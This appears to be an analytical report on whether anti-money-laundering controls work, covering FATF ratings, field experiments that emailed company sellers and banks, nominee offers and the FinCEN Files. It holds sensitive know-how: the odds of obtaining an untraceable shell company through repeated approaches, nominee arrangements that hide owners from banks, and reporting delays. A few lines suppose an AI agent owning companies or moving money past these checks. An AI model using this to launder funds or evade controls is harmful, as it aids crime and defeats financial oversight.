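Governments judge whether AML controls work through *mutual evaluations*, in which officials from several countries examine another country's system and rate both its laws and its results. By the end of 2021, evaluators had assessed 120 of the 205 jurisdictions committed to the FATF's standards. Most received good ratings for their laws but poor ratings for their results.

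### How an evaluation works

The FATF has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies cover most other countries. They all assess countries by the same method, which the *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) explains. Assessors rate *technical compliance*, or how far a country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 Recommendations. For each Recommendation, a country can be compliant (no shortcomings), largely compliant (minor ones), partially compliant (moderate ones) or non-compliant (major ones).

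They also rate *effectiveness* against 11 *Immediate Outcomes*, goals a working system should achieve, such as confiscating the proceeds of crime. Three of the 11 concern money for terrorism and for weapons of mass destruction. A country rated high on an outcome achieves it to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements. A country rated substantial achieves it to a large extent and needs moderate improvements, one rated moderate achieves it to some extent and needs major improvements, and one rated low hardly achieves it at all. The FATF counts only high and substantial ratings as effective.

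For the city official's shell company, technical compliance covers whether the law requires anyone to record her as the beneficial owner, and effectiveness covers whether police who look up the company can actually find her name. The FinIntegrity website explains that there is no checklist for effectiveness, so assessors have to judge how far the country achieves each outcome. According to the FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology*, the country has to demonstrate that its action is effective.

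After the evaluation, the country enters regular follow-up or, if it did worse, enhanced follow-up with more frequent reports. The worst results lead to a review that can end on the *grey list*, a public list of countries that have serious gaps in their controls and have promised to close them by agreed dates. In the fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2013, any of these results could trigger a review:

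- partially compliant or non-compliant ratings on at least 20 Recommendations
- the same ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations, such as the one on customer due diligence
- low ratings on at least six outcomes
- low or moderate ratings on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low

A country could therefore be moderate on all 11 outcomes, and need major improvements everywhere, without its effectiveness ratings triggering a review.

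The grey list had 22 entries in February 2026, by a count of those named in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list*. In October the FATF removed four countries from the list. A separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* advises American banks to consider the lists when they assess risk, but says that grey-listing does not in itself require extra checks on every customer with a link to the country. The threat of being listed seems to push governments to reform. By 2022 the FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 of them had made the required reforms and left the process.

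### Good laws and poor results

In the 120 evaluations, on average, 76% of the ratings for technical compliance were satisfactory, compared with 21% of those for effectiveness. (In its summary, the FATF describes the 76% as a share of countries, but its chart shows an average of ratings.) FATF members did better than other countries on both technical compliance (85% compared with 73%) and effectiveness (43% compared with 14%).

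The gap is wide in every part of the system that the official would encounter:

| Area | Countries with satisfactory laws | Countries with effective practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports by firms | 81% | 3% |
| Supervision of firms | 68% | 10% |
| Ownership of companies and trusts | 52% | 9% |
| Use of financial intelligence | nearly 85% | 28% |
| Investigating and prosecuting laundering | nearly 85% | 9% |
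| Confiscation | nearly 85% | 19% |

In the first two rows, the figures for law cover only financial firms, while those for practice cover all firms with AML duties. The 85% is a single figure for the last three rows combined.

Timing somewhat exaggerates the gap between the ratings for law and those for effectiveness. The FATF updated the ratings for law whenever a country passed reforms, but kept the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluation. In the FATF (2025) edition of the fourth-round table, Albania's rating for its law on freezing terrorist assets rose from partially compliant to compliant between 2018 and 2023, while all 11 of its effectiveness ratings stayed the same. Some countries may also have had little time to use their new laws. Nearly two-thirds of a sample of 59 countries had completed their national risk assessment within a year of the assessors' visit.

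The 3% for checks and reports by firms is the worst result, and no FATF member is among the successes. But this outcome combined banks with much weaker businesses. In the sample, banks reported suspicions in line with the country's risks in 72% of countries, while corporate service providers did so in 6%. The official would probably face a bank that is more careful than the 3% suggests, and a seller of companies that is about as careless as it suggests.

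Nominees like the official's remain a problem for controls on company ownership. About two-thirds of the sampled countries allowed nominees, but little more than a third had adequate safeguards. Checking who owns a company in several places, such as a register and banks' files, seems necessary but isn't enough. Every country with an effective rating did this, but 84% of the countries that did it were rated low or moderate.

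Most investigators go after easy cases, most commonly *self-laundering*, in which the person who commits the crime also hides the proceeds, often with small sums and simple methods. Countries rarely reported many cases against professionals who launder for others, although these cases involve more money. All 59 sampled countries could confiscate property after a conviction, but few seemed to make it a priority.

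### The fifth round

The FATF redesigned its evaluations to put more weight on results. Countries now face one about every six years. Assessors concentrate on the largest risks and re-examine only laws that have changed. Each country gets a short list of key recommended actions and has three years to complete them. If it doesn't finish in time, the FATF automatically sends a high-level mission and issues a public statement. Countries can no longer expect a better rating for prosecuting self-launderers whose crimes pose little risk.

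Another change makes old and new ratings hard to compare. In the fourth round, one outcome covered supervision of all kinds of firms, and another covered those firms' own checks. In the fifth round, one outcome covers supervision and firms' checks for banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency businesses, and another covers both for non-financial businesses and professions.

Latvia was the first country in the world to go through the new process, according to the legal journal eucrim. By 26 May 2026, the table kept by the FATF (2026) contained seven countries, none of which had a low rating:

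| Country | High | Substantial | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Serbia | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Singapore | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Austria | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Belgium | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The seven countries together have 43 effective ratings out of 77, or 56%. Most of the apparent improvement on 21% comes from Latvia and Serbia, which were evaluated by MONEYVAL, a regional body of the Council of Europe. The other five are FATF members and have 26 effective ratings out of 55, or 47%, which is only slightly above the 43% that members achieved in the fourth round.

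Six of the seven are rated effective on financial firms, but only Singapore is on non-financial businesses and professions. Comparing the six out of seven with the old 3% would overstate any improvement at banks, because the old outcome also covered non-financial businesses, which lowered its ratings. Three of the seven are effective on company ownership, three on prosecuting laundering and four on confiscation.

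These seven are also far from typical. FATF president Giles Thomson said at the organization's October 2026 meeting that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The FATF also approved evaluations of the United States and Mexico at that meeting, which are due to be published in December, according to Infobae's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026).

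### Canada on both scales

The FATF's evaluation of Canada, published in September 2026, took 14 months (CityNews, *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases*, 2026). Assessors from six FATF members and a regional body spent three weeks in Canada, held more than 80 sessions and interviewed about 700 people, according to *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

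Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that Canada's laws satisfied about 90% of the Recommendations. Canada was non-compliant with none and partially compliant with four, which cover confiscation, company ownership, supervision of financial firms, and supervision of non-financial firms. In 2016 it had been non-compliant with five and partially compliant with six. Its effectiveness was rated substantial on six outcomes (55%) and moderate on five. Canada moved from enhanced to regular follow-up and has three years to complete twelve key actions.

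Canada is better at gathering information than at acting on it. Federal police used material from FINTRAC, the national financial intelligence unit, in 94% of their cases involving laundering or possession offences, according to The Tribune's *Canada must step up prosecution of complex money laundering cases*. But Canada prosecuted too few professional launderers for the scale of the problem. One reason is that prosecutors often drop laundering charges in plea deals that secure convictions for other crimes with higher maximum sentences, according to Juno News' *Dirty money prosecutions fall short despite favourable international review*. As in Ireland, a useful bank report may therefore never lead to a laundering conviction, so the rating may understate how much the controls help the police.

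Juno News also reports that authorities seized or restrained more than $1 billion during the review period. About $333 million was forfeited in criminal cases and $199 million in civil ones. Forfeitures came to about half the amount seized or restrained, much as in Europol's 2016 survey. These totals don't measure the share of criminal income that Canada recovers, and a country can get a better grade without anyone knowing whether that share has risen.

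### Activity and effects on crime

Some of the harshest judgements on the system come from the FATF's own leaders. Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then its executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate". Elsewhere he said that everyone was doing badly, though some less badly than others. In 2021 Marcus Pleyer, then the FATF's president, described "a widespread failure in effective supervision and compliance".

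Lewis's figure fits the ratings, since no FATF member scored above moderate on preventive measures in the evaluations up to 2021. A moderate rating still means that a country achieves the outcome to some extent, so the figure doesn't mean that banks never stop anyone.

A more basic criticism of the ratings is that "effectiveness" mostly means that authorities and firms do what the standards expect of them. The outcome on prosecution requires countries to investigate laundering and punish offenders with dissuasive sanctions, and the one on financial intelligence requires authorities to use it. None of the 11 outcomes requires crime to fall or laundering to become more expensive. A few, such as preventing the misuse of companies, describe a real effect, but assessors have to infer it from what the authorities show them. A government that prosecutes more launderers can therefore improve its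 rating even if crime stays the same. Findley and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Halliday, Levi and Reuter that called the whole AML system a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with little behind it.

Disputes about a rating are harder to settle because ratings depend partly on judgement. Transparency International's *Stopping Dirty Money* (2019) converted the ratings into points, from 0 for low to 3 for high, and expressed each country's total as a percentage of the maximum. The average for 70 countries was 32%, just under the 33% a country would get if rated moderate on everything. The United Kingdom scored highest, which dismayed anti-corruption groups there, who pointed to multiple shortcomings in the review. Sweden was among the nine countries above 50%. Yet Findley and colleagues note that Scandinavia's largest banks, which are among the most strictly regulated in the world, had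 recently been exposed as participants in huge laundering schemes that lasted years.

The FATF replies that most other international standard-setters check only whether countries have adopted the rules, whereas it also examines results and sets "a very high bar". That is a fair point, and the low scores suggest that assessors don't simply give their colleagues good ratings. The changes in the fifth round should also make it harder to earn a good rating with trivial cases. The basic objection remains, but the FATF could hardly resolve it alone, because estimates of criminal income are so rough.

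### What a rating says about a determined customer

A rating does not measure the city official's chance of being caught. A rating of "substantial" does not mean that banks would refuse any particular percentage of people like her. Assessors rely on interviews, documents and statistics. They do not try to buy a shell company under a false name, as researchers have done, so their evidence is best on customers whom somebody has already noticed.

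The ratings are also relative to each country's risks. Albania was rated "substantial" on preventive measures in the fourth round, a rating no FATF member received. A small financial centre may need less elaborate controls to deal with its risks, so Albanian banks may be no harder to fool than British ones. The scale was not meant to compare the strength of the checks, which is what would matter to a launderer.

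She can also choose a country with weaker controls than the average. If nine countries out of ten would refuse her a company, she can buy one in the tenth. That company is less useful if banks elsewhere distrust companies from that country, which they are more likely to do if the country is grey-listed. But a country rated moderate on everything may never be listed.

Bad ratings are more informative than good ones. If assessors find that company sellers rarely check their customers, a determined buyer will probably get a company. But even where sellers usually check, the buyer may get one by using a nominee whose documents are in order. Austria and Latvia both have high ratings on company ownership, which is good evidence that their police can usually find out who owns an ordinary company. These ratings are much weaker evidence that the police could find an owner who had planned for the search,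 and they provide almost no evidence about a company whose real human owner lets an AI agent make the decisions.

Ratings also go out of date. Assessors visited Latvia in November 2024, and MONEYVAL published the report in February 2026. Evaluations are six years apart, so banks and investors may still be relying on the findings from that visit in the early 2030s. By then, launderers will have had years to adapt to the controls the assessors saw.

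## Experiments in asking for shell companies and bank accounts

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, emailed thousands of company sellers and banks to see how they would respond to someone like the city official. In their first experiment, about 9% of messages to company sellers led to an offer of a shell company with no identification required. Neither sellers nor banks paid much attention to how risky the customer looked.

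### Writing to company sellers

The first project, Global Shell Games, began around 2011. Findley and colleagues searched Google for terms such as "company formation" for every country and compiled a list of 3,773 corporate service providers. They wrote to these firms as 21 invented consultants from northern Europe, Australasia, West Africa, Central Asia and the United States. Each consultant gave the usual reasons for wanting a company, which were to limit his legal liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He also asked what it would cost and what identity documents he would need.

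Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) point out in *Anonymous shell companies* that if providers were simply asked whether they check their customers, they would probably claim to obey the law even if they didn't. The researchers defend their deception partly on the ground that each enquiry took a provider only five to ten minutes.

The researchers assigned customers to providers at random. One provider might hear from a Norwegian, and another from a consultant whose country has a reputation for corruption. Some messages included extra text, for example about legal penalties. Random assignment should spread careful and careless providers evenly across the customers, so a large difference in the replies must come from the customer or the extra text. If providers followed the risk-based approach, the riskier consultants would get more refusals and more demands for documents.

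The researchers wrote again if a provider did not answer within about a week, or if it answered but ignored the question about documents. They sorted the results into five categories. Two covered providers that never replied and providers that refused the business. Providers that offered a company were "compliant" if they required a certified copy of the owner's photo identification, usually a passport, and "partially compliant" if they accepted an uncertified copy. They were "non-compliant" if they required no identification, which would leave the company close to untraceable.

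The researchers made 7,146 approaches, usually two to each provider at least three months apart. They got no reply to 4,365 of them and a refusal to 747. In 1,418 cases the provider offered a company but asked for identification, and in 616 cases it offered one without asking for any. These 616 offers are 9% of approaches, 22% of replies and 30% of all offers.

The 8.7% is the most useful figure for predicting what a buyer would get, because a provider who doesn't reply sells her nothing. The 30% is a better measure of how sellers treat the customers they accept. Silence is hard to interpret because a provider might ignore emails that look suspicious, or might never answer foreigners. Refusals were about as common for low-risk customers as for high-risk ones, which suggests that few of the providers who refused were worried about crime.

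An emailed offer also might not lead to a formed company. A provider that asked for no identity documents by email might still demand a passport before filing the papers, and a dishonest one might take the money and deliver nothing. The coding could also make providers look more careful than they are, because it counted any provider that asked for a passport copy as at least partially compliant, even if that provider would have accepted someone else's passport.

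### Rich countries and offshore centres

To compare places, Findley and colleagues calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer has to approach to get one offer with no identification required. If 5% of approaches lead to such an offer, the count is 20. The worldwide count was about 11, compared with more than 25 in offshore financial centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). OECD members include the founders of the FATF, which wrote the rule the providers were breaking. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States did especially badly.

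American providers rarely answered, probably because many deal only with domestic customers. Of 2,996 approaches, 2,336 got no reply and 324 were refused. Another 62 led to an offer that required identification, and 274 to an offer that did not. So American providers who were willing to sell asked for no identification 82% of the time, compared with 20% in the rest of the world. Providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, who do much of the selling to foreigners, were particularly careless.

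Nearly half of the providers on the list were American, which affects how far the headline numbers apply elsewhere. The list was a convenience sample, because no complete list of company sellers exists. The share of approaches that led to an untraceable company is less sensitive to the make-up of the list than the share of replies that did. Leaving out the United States lowers the first from 8.7% to 8.2% and the second from 22% to 16%.

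Offshore centres probably did better because the FATF and its richest members had spent years pressing them to reform. Allred and colleagues found other signs of this when they analysed 2,161 messages from the same project to 1,639 providers in 176 countries, all from customers in rich countries with little corruption. Some messages mentioned the FATF's rules, and others added a warning about penalties or an appeal to do the right thing. These additions made little difference in the sample as a whole, but providers in tax havens responded to them. In a later survey, about 70% of firms did not know of the international standards, and awareness was higher in tax havens.

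The warning about penalties may even have backfired. In *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), which covers 1,264 firms, providers that received the warning were less likely to reply and less likely to comply. This may be because of how the messages were written. As Allred and colleagues describe them, the consultant mentioned the penalties and then hinted that he would rather not disclose his identity. Careful firms may have ignored such a customer, which would reduce both replies and demands for a passport without making companies easier to get.

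The FATF's ratings are a poor guide to how providers behave. Allred and colleagues compared their results with countries' ratings on three Recommendations from an earlier round of evaluations. The two ratings on customer due diligence, one for banks and one for other businesses, explained almost none of the variation between firms, and the rating on company ownership explained less than 4%.

Findley and colleagues found a stronger link when they compared their scores for countries' laws in 2010 with the average behaviour of providers in some twenty jurisdictions. The laws accounted for about 17% of the variation. The link is stronger partly because averages hide the variation between firms in the same country, which no national rating can explain. Stricter laws do seem to go with better checks, but a country's laws alone don't reveal much about how a particular provider will respond.

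### What persistence achieves

Nine messages out of ten failed to get an untraceable company, which may sound like a reasonable defence. But a buyer needs only one offer, and emails cost almost nothing. If each approach succeeds with probability p, and approaches are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one offer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each approach has an 8.7% chance of producing an offer, a buyer who makes 11 approaches, roughly the average number needed, has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The chance rises to 84% after 20 approaches. Sending 33 emails, which takes a person little effort and an AI agent even less, raises it to 95%.

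The table applies the formula to different groups of countries, using success rates implied by the Dodgy Shopping Count. The offshore rate is an upper limit because the offshore count was above 25.

| Where the buyer looks | Chance per approach | Chance after 10 approaches | Chance after 33 approaches | Approaches needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 8.7% | 60% | 95% | 33 |
| OECD countries | 10% | 65% | 97% | 29 |
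| Developing countries | 8.3% | 58% | 94% | 35 |
| Offshore centres | 4% | 34% | 74% | 74 |

Offshore providers were less than half as likely as those in the OECD to make such an offer, but a buyer could make up for this by writing to about 45 more of them. To keep the chance of success after 33 approaches below 10%, the share of approaches that succeed would have to fall from 8.7% to about 0.3%. If a country cut careless offers by half, a buyer who made 33 approaches would still have a 77% chance of success.

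These figures assume that replies are independent, which is roughly true if the buyer picks providers at random from the whole list. Replies within one country are less independent, because providers there share the same laws and supervisors. Suppose that 17.4% of approaches would succeed in half of all countries and none would in the other half. The average is still 8.7%, but a buyer who makes all 33 approaches in one randomly chosen country has only about a 50% chance of any success, because every approach would fail in half of the countries. She could largely avoid this problem by spreading her approaches across countries.

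Something in the buyer's message could also put off one provider after another. The 8.7% is an average over many different customers, so her own rate might be lower. This is probably a smaller problem, since providers reacted so little to the differences between customers that the researchers invented.

The buyer might already know which states or firms ask few questions, and once she has found a careless seller, she can return to it for more companies. But every approach gives someone a chance to notice her, and the emails don't show whether any provider reported a consultant to the authorities. So 33 approaches is a rough estimate for a buyer with no contacts or local knowledge. An experienced criminal would probably need far fewer.

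### The repeat ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches drawn from a larger pool of more than 6,000 providers. Many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership between the two rounds, especially in 2012 and 2013, so the results allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The published percentages below do not add up to exactly 100.

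| Result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, uncertified identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, no identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

The average number of approaches needed to get an untraceable company fell from about 11 to 10. Findley and colleagues say that providers' performance may have declined, but that the differences may be too slight to put much weight on. Their comparison is tentative because the two lists of providers differed. The second search for providers was more exacting, which may have added firms that never answer foreigners. Some new providers had also opened and others had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers.

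If every approach were independent, a rise of 1.3 percentage points would be slightly more than chance usually produces in samples of this size. But the researchers wrote to the same providers more than once, so one careless firm could account for several of the offers. The rise could easily reflect a few firms joining or leaving the list.

In the table, demands for certified identification fell by about four points, and refusals rose by about the same amount. Some careful providers may have stopped dealing with unknown foreigners altogether, in which case a fall in "full compliance" would partly reflect greater caution. Among providers still willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from 30% to about 40%, so the remaining sellers may have become less careful on average.

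On either reading, the repeat experiment shows no sign of improvement, even though the law changed a great deal over the decade. This may be because the main reform, public ownership registers, relied on companies' declarations and did not require proof of identity.

Providers' responses also varied little with customer risk in both rounds. This is the experiments' main finding, and it is more reliable than the comparison over time because randomization was done within each round, so changes in the pool can't affect it.

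### Nominees that nobody asked for

A provider that demands a passport can still help the official to hide by supplying nominee directors and shareholders. To see how often providers volunteer this help, Nielson and Sharman (2022) searched the replies to the later experiments, which made 20,079 contacts with company sellers from 2019 to 2021. Their report for the World Bank and UNODC, *Signatures for Sale*, covers offers of nominees, including local residents who would fill those roles. None of the researchers' messages had mentioned nominees.

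Nielson and Sharman report that 14% of active responses (replies from providers willing to do business) included such an offer. This is slightly too high, because their 473 offers include 75 from providers that refused the customer, while the 3,373 active responses exclude refusals. Without those 75, the share is 12%.

Most of the offers came from providers that followed the identification rules. Among willing providers, 15% of those that demanded the owner's identification mentioned nominees, compared with 8% of those that didn't demand it. This may be because a customer who doesn't have to identify herself has less need for a nominee. If the official buys from a provider that follows the rules, her passport will be in its files, and police with a court order could in theory get it. But the public record will show the nominee, and police have to know which provider to ask.

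Nielson and Sharman stress that most nominee arrangements are probably lawful and innocent. Some countries require a company to have a resident director, and their search counted offers to supply one as mentions of nominees. That may explain part of the high figure for Singapore, where 43 of 60 active responses mentioned nominees. Providers in countries with ownership registers offered nominees more often, in 3.2% of contacts compared with 1.8% elsewhere. Registers may create demand for nominees, or countries where nominees are common may be more likely to set up registers. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

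Some providers also offered to deceive the bank. A seller in Vanuatu proposed a "nominee beneficial owner", who would pose to the bank as the owner of the business, though the seller still wanted the real owner's identity documents. The price was $2,800 plus 0.5% of the money passing through the account. On the official's $300,000, this comes to $4,300, or 1.4%, far less than the 8% median fee for laundering in American court cases. The fee covers only one part of the job, but banks' checks are supposed to make that part difficult.

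The researchers wrote to another seller, operating in the United States and the Seychelles, using a slightly altered name from an American sanctions list. The seller recommended a ready-made company with nominees and an existing bank account, so that the bank would never see the real owner. This single reply doesn't show how often sellers make such offers to sanctioned people.

There is no clear evidence that the customer's risk affected the offers. Providers mentioned nominees in 1.8% of contacts when the customer insisted on secrecy, compared with 2.0% when he did not. They mentioned nominees in 1.2% of contacts with customers whose names resembled those on the sanctions list, compared with 2.1% for low-risk customers, but there were only 486 contacts using such names and the difference was not statistically significant. Nielson and Sharman made 12 comparisons of this kind, some of them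 about powers of attorney, which can give the real owner control of a company that a nominee appears to run. One was significant at the 5% level, but 12 independent tests would produce at least one such result 46% of the time even if risk had no effect.

### Asking banks for accounts

A shell company is of limited use to the official until it has a bank account. Banks face much closer supervision and much larger fines than company sellers, so we might expect them to distinguish more carefully between customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Banking bad?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025).

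This time, the researchers registered a dozen real companies in different countries and used them to send over 15,000 emails asking 5,000 internationally connected banks for accounts. Some companies came from countries associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and others from countries that should not have raised concern.

*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft, explains the design in more detail. The companies meant to signal corruption came from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, and those meant to signal tax evasion came from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. A trust in Pakistan was meant to signal a risk of terrorist financing, and companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. Some of the emails referred to the identification rules or the penalties for breaking them. Others said that secrecy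 was essential and that the owner would not reveal his identity.

The researchers also varied how valuable the customer appeared. Each email gave the company's turnover over five years as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. These statements were true, because the company's owner was one of the researchers and had worked on projects of each size. The researchers avoided false statements because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, but they did not tell the banks that the enquiry was part of a study.

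Findley and colleagues found that banks differentiated between high-risk and low-risk companies only marginally, if at all. This applied to how often banks replied, offered an account and properly identified the owner. Banks also did not treat a company with 60 times the turnover noticeably differently. Under the risk-based approach, the Pakistani trust should have met far more resistance than the company from New Zealand. The researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and they expected banks to be very sensitive to risk.

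The abstract in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes the banks slightly more favorably, as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward", with effects of small magnitude. The two descriptions are compatible, because in an experiment with 15,000 emails a difference can be statistically clear and still be too small to matter much to a customer.

The experiment shows that banks do not reserve their strictest checks for the riskiest customers. This does not mean their checks are weak. A bank that demanded certified documents from every company would also treat risky and safe customers alike, yet it would be hard to fool. How easily the official could open an account depends on how good the standard check is.

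Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which the British regulator found that more than half of banks had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks justified this by saying that the customers were "very nice" or "from a respectable family". The survey covered existing customers, so its findings don't depend on how anyone answers emails from strangers.

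### Why banks might treat customers alike

Findley and colleagues compare three explanations. The simplest is that a bank weighs the fees it can earn against the risk of punishment. Such a bank should be wary of the Pakistani trust and eager for the company with $30 million. A more cynical version is that banks don't care about crime and will take anyone who pays. This would explain why risky companies did about as well as safe ones, but banks that cared only about fees should still have preferred the richest customer, and these banks didn't.

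Another possible explanation comes from behavioural economics, which studies how people's judgements depart from careful calculation. A mention of terrorism or penalties might alarm a banker more than the facts justify. Findley and colleagues say this approach fits some of the results but sometimes predicts larger effects than they observed.

They think the most promising explanation is what they call *organizational scripts*, the habits and standard procedures a large organization uses to handle routine requests. A bank writes manuals, checklists and email templates so that employees won't make up their own rules. When a company asks for an account, the employee recognises the type of request and sends the standard answer, whether the company comes from Auckland or Islamabad and whether its turnover is $500,000 or $30 million. If they are right, regulators are asking bank employees to use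 the individual judgement that these procedures are meant to remove.

The scripts theory explains better than its rivals why both risk and reward had so little effect, and it fits FATF officials' complaints about box-ticking. But it explains the company sellers less well. Some of them are one-person businesses with little need for manuals, and according to the 2021 draft, the theory predicts that they will respond more to risk than banks do. Yet they were largely insensitive to it too. Small sellers might have routines of their own, or they might have little to fear from regulators. Either way, it seems that scripts can't be the whole explanation, and the published abstract claims only "suggestive support" for such theories.

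The timing of the test might explain this result. A first email asking about fees and documents may reach a junior employee, who sends a standard list. The bank might assess the risk only when the company applies, and might then ask the Pakistani trust many more questions. An experiment that codes only the emails would miss those later checks. It would still show that banks rarely use the information available at the start, but the risk-based approach might fail less completely than the emails suggest.

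The results also describe only banks that answer emails from strangers. Before the experiment, the team sent harmless enquiries to every bank on the list, and about 75% did not reply. The team then telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied and reached fewer than a quarter of them. Most failures to reply therefore probably had nothing to do with screening. Banks that never answer emails might be stricter or more lenient than the banks in the results when a lawyer introduces the customer.

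A standard procedure is also predictable, which helps anyone who plans ahead. If the official learns which documents one bank requires, she can prepare them for the next, and a nominee whose passport satisfies one checklist may satisfy many. An AI agent that had found a person willing to sign for it would have the same advantage. Checks that varied with the customer's risk would be harder to prepare for, but they would require judgement that banks showed little sign of using.

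## What leaked records show about flagged clients

The experiments with shell companies and bank accounts tested whether a stranger could obtain one. They couldn't show what happens months later, when a bank's staff have begun to suspect the customer. Banks aren't allowed to discuss their suspicious activity reports, so most of what outsiders know about this stage comes from leaks and from court cases against banks. Both describe many customers who kept moving money after their bank had reported them or decided to drop them.

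### The FinCEN Files

American banks send their reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). BuzzFeed News obtained more than 2,100 of these reports and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published its findings in September 2020. According to ICIJ's *Global banks defy U.S. crackdowns by serving oligarchs, criminals and terrorists*, the reports cover more than $2 trillion in payments between 1999 and 2017 that banks' compliance staff had flagged as possibly criminal. Deutsche Bank ($1.3 trillion) and JPMorgan ($514 billion) account for about nine-tenths of that total.

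The $2 trillion is the total value of transactions that banks flagged as suspicious, so it can't be compared with estimates of laundered money. The leaked reports are also very unusual. They make up less than 0.02% of the 12 million or more reports that firms filed between 2011 and 2017, and they average almost $1 billion each. If all the reports averaged that much, the total would be over $11 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the world produces in a year. According to ICIJ's *About the FinCEN Files investigation*, congressional investigators looking into Russian interference in the 2016 election had requested some of the records, and FinCEN had gathered others for law enforcement agencies, so most of these customers were probably already of interest to investigators.

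ICIJ also found that in half of the reports, the bank lacked information about at least one entity behind the payments. Much of the money passed through *correspondent banking*, in which a large bank lets foreign banks make dollar payments through its accounts. The large bank then handles money for people it has never dealt with, so the finding doesn't mean that banks couldn't identify half of their own customers.

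NoviRex, a British company whose official address was a small shop in Cardiff, got its dollars through its Latvian bank, ABLV, which had a dollar account at JPMorgan. NoviRex described itself as a domestic appliances business, but it paid $200,000 for "lingerie" and almost $400,000 for "knee-boots", while its published accounts showed spending of less than $2,500 a year. JPMorgan passed on 706 payments worth at least $230 million between 2010 and 2015. The bank didn't report millions of dollars of payments to the political consultant Paul Manafort, some of them from NoviRex, until years later, after the press had taken an interest in him.

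JPMorgan couldn't always identify its direct customers either. ABSI Enterprises, a shell company, had an account at the bank until 2013 and moved more than $1 billion through it between 2010 and 2015. In 2015, after a Russian news site linked a similarly named company to an alleged mafia boss, compliance staff searched their files for ABSI's owner but couldn't find out who it was. The alleged mafia boss says he had no knowledge of ABSI.

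Deutsche Bank's software flagged one anonymous British shell company a dozen times, but staff did not act on the alerts. The bank still processed $2.6 billion and filed no report for years, until a separate scandal exposed the company.

### Reporting a payment and stopping it

An American bank that finds a payment suspicious may refuse to make it, but often it only has to file a report. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. If the city official's bank becomes suspicious of her $300,000 on 1 March, it can forward the money that afternoon and file its report on 31 March.

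The bank can also keep her as a customer. Official guidance from 2021, reproduced by the legal news site JD Supra, states that no rule requires a bank to end a relationship after any number of reports. FinCEN had suggested since 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many banks came to believe that they had to re-examine each reported customer. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by FinCEN and the banking regulators, states that they do not have to if their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed. Under its optional schedule, the second report is due 150 days after the bank first noticed something wrong.

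According to the BBC's *FinCEN Files*, a bank with evidence of crime should stop moving the money, not just report the customer to the authorities. But suspecting a crime falls well short of having evidence of it, and a bank that has only a suspicion has a good deal of discretion.

There are sensible reasons to report an account without freezing it. Most alarms are false, and a bank that froze every account it reported would do to many innocent people what Alida's bank did to her. A report lets somebody with more information decide. But FinCEN has roughly 270 employees and receives more than two million reports a year, about 7,400 per employee. Police forces also search the reports and often find them useful, but usually long after the payment. Countries such as Austria froze reported accounts automatically, but in the United States a report usually doesn't stop the payment. An AI agent trying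 to spend $300,000 on computing power would need far less than 30 days.

### HSBC and a Ponzi scheme

The clearest documented example is World Capital Market (WCM), an investment scheme that promised to double people's money in 100 days and cost its victims an estimated $80 million. It had accounts at HSBC in Hong Kong while HSBC was on probation. The bank had admitted in 2012 to laundering at least $881 million for drug cartels, and a court-appointed monitor was watching its controls.

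California regulators told HSBC in September 2013 that they were investigating WCM. On 29 October the bank's US compliance staff filed their first report, on more than $6 million, noting allegations of a Ponzi scheme and that the payments had no apparent lawful purpose. They filed a second in February 2014, on $15.4 million, and a third in March, on $9.2 million linked to an associated company. Four days after the third report, the US Securities and Exchange Commission obtained an order meant to freeze the scheme's assets. Over the following week WCM withdrew more than $7 million from the Hong Kong accounts, emptying them, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project's *HSBC Moved Vast Sums of Dirty Money After Paying Record Laundering Fine* (2020). HSBC closed the accounts in April.

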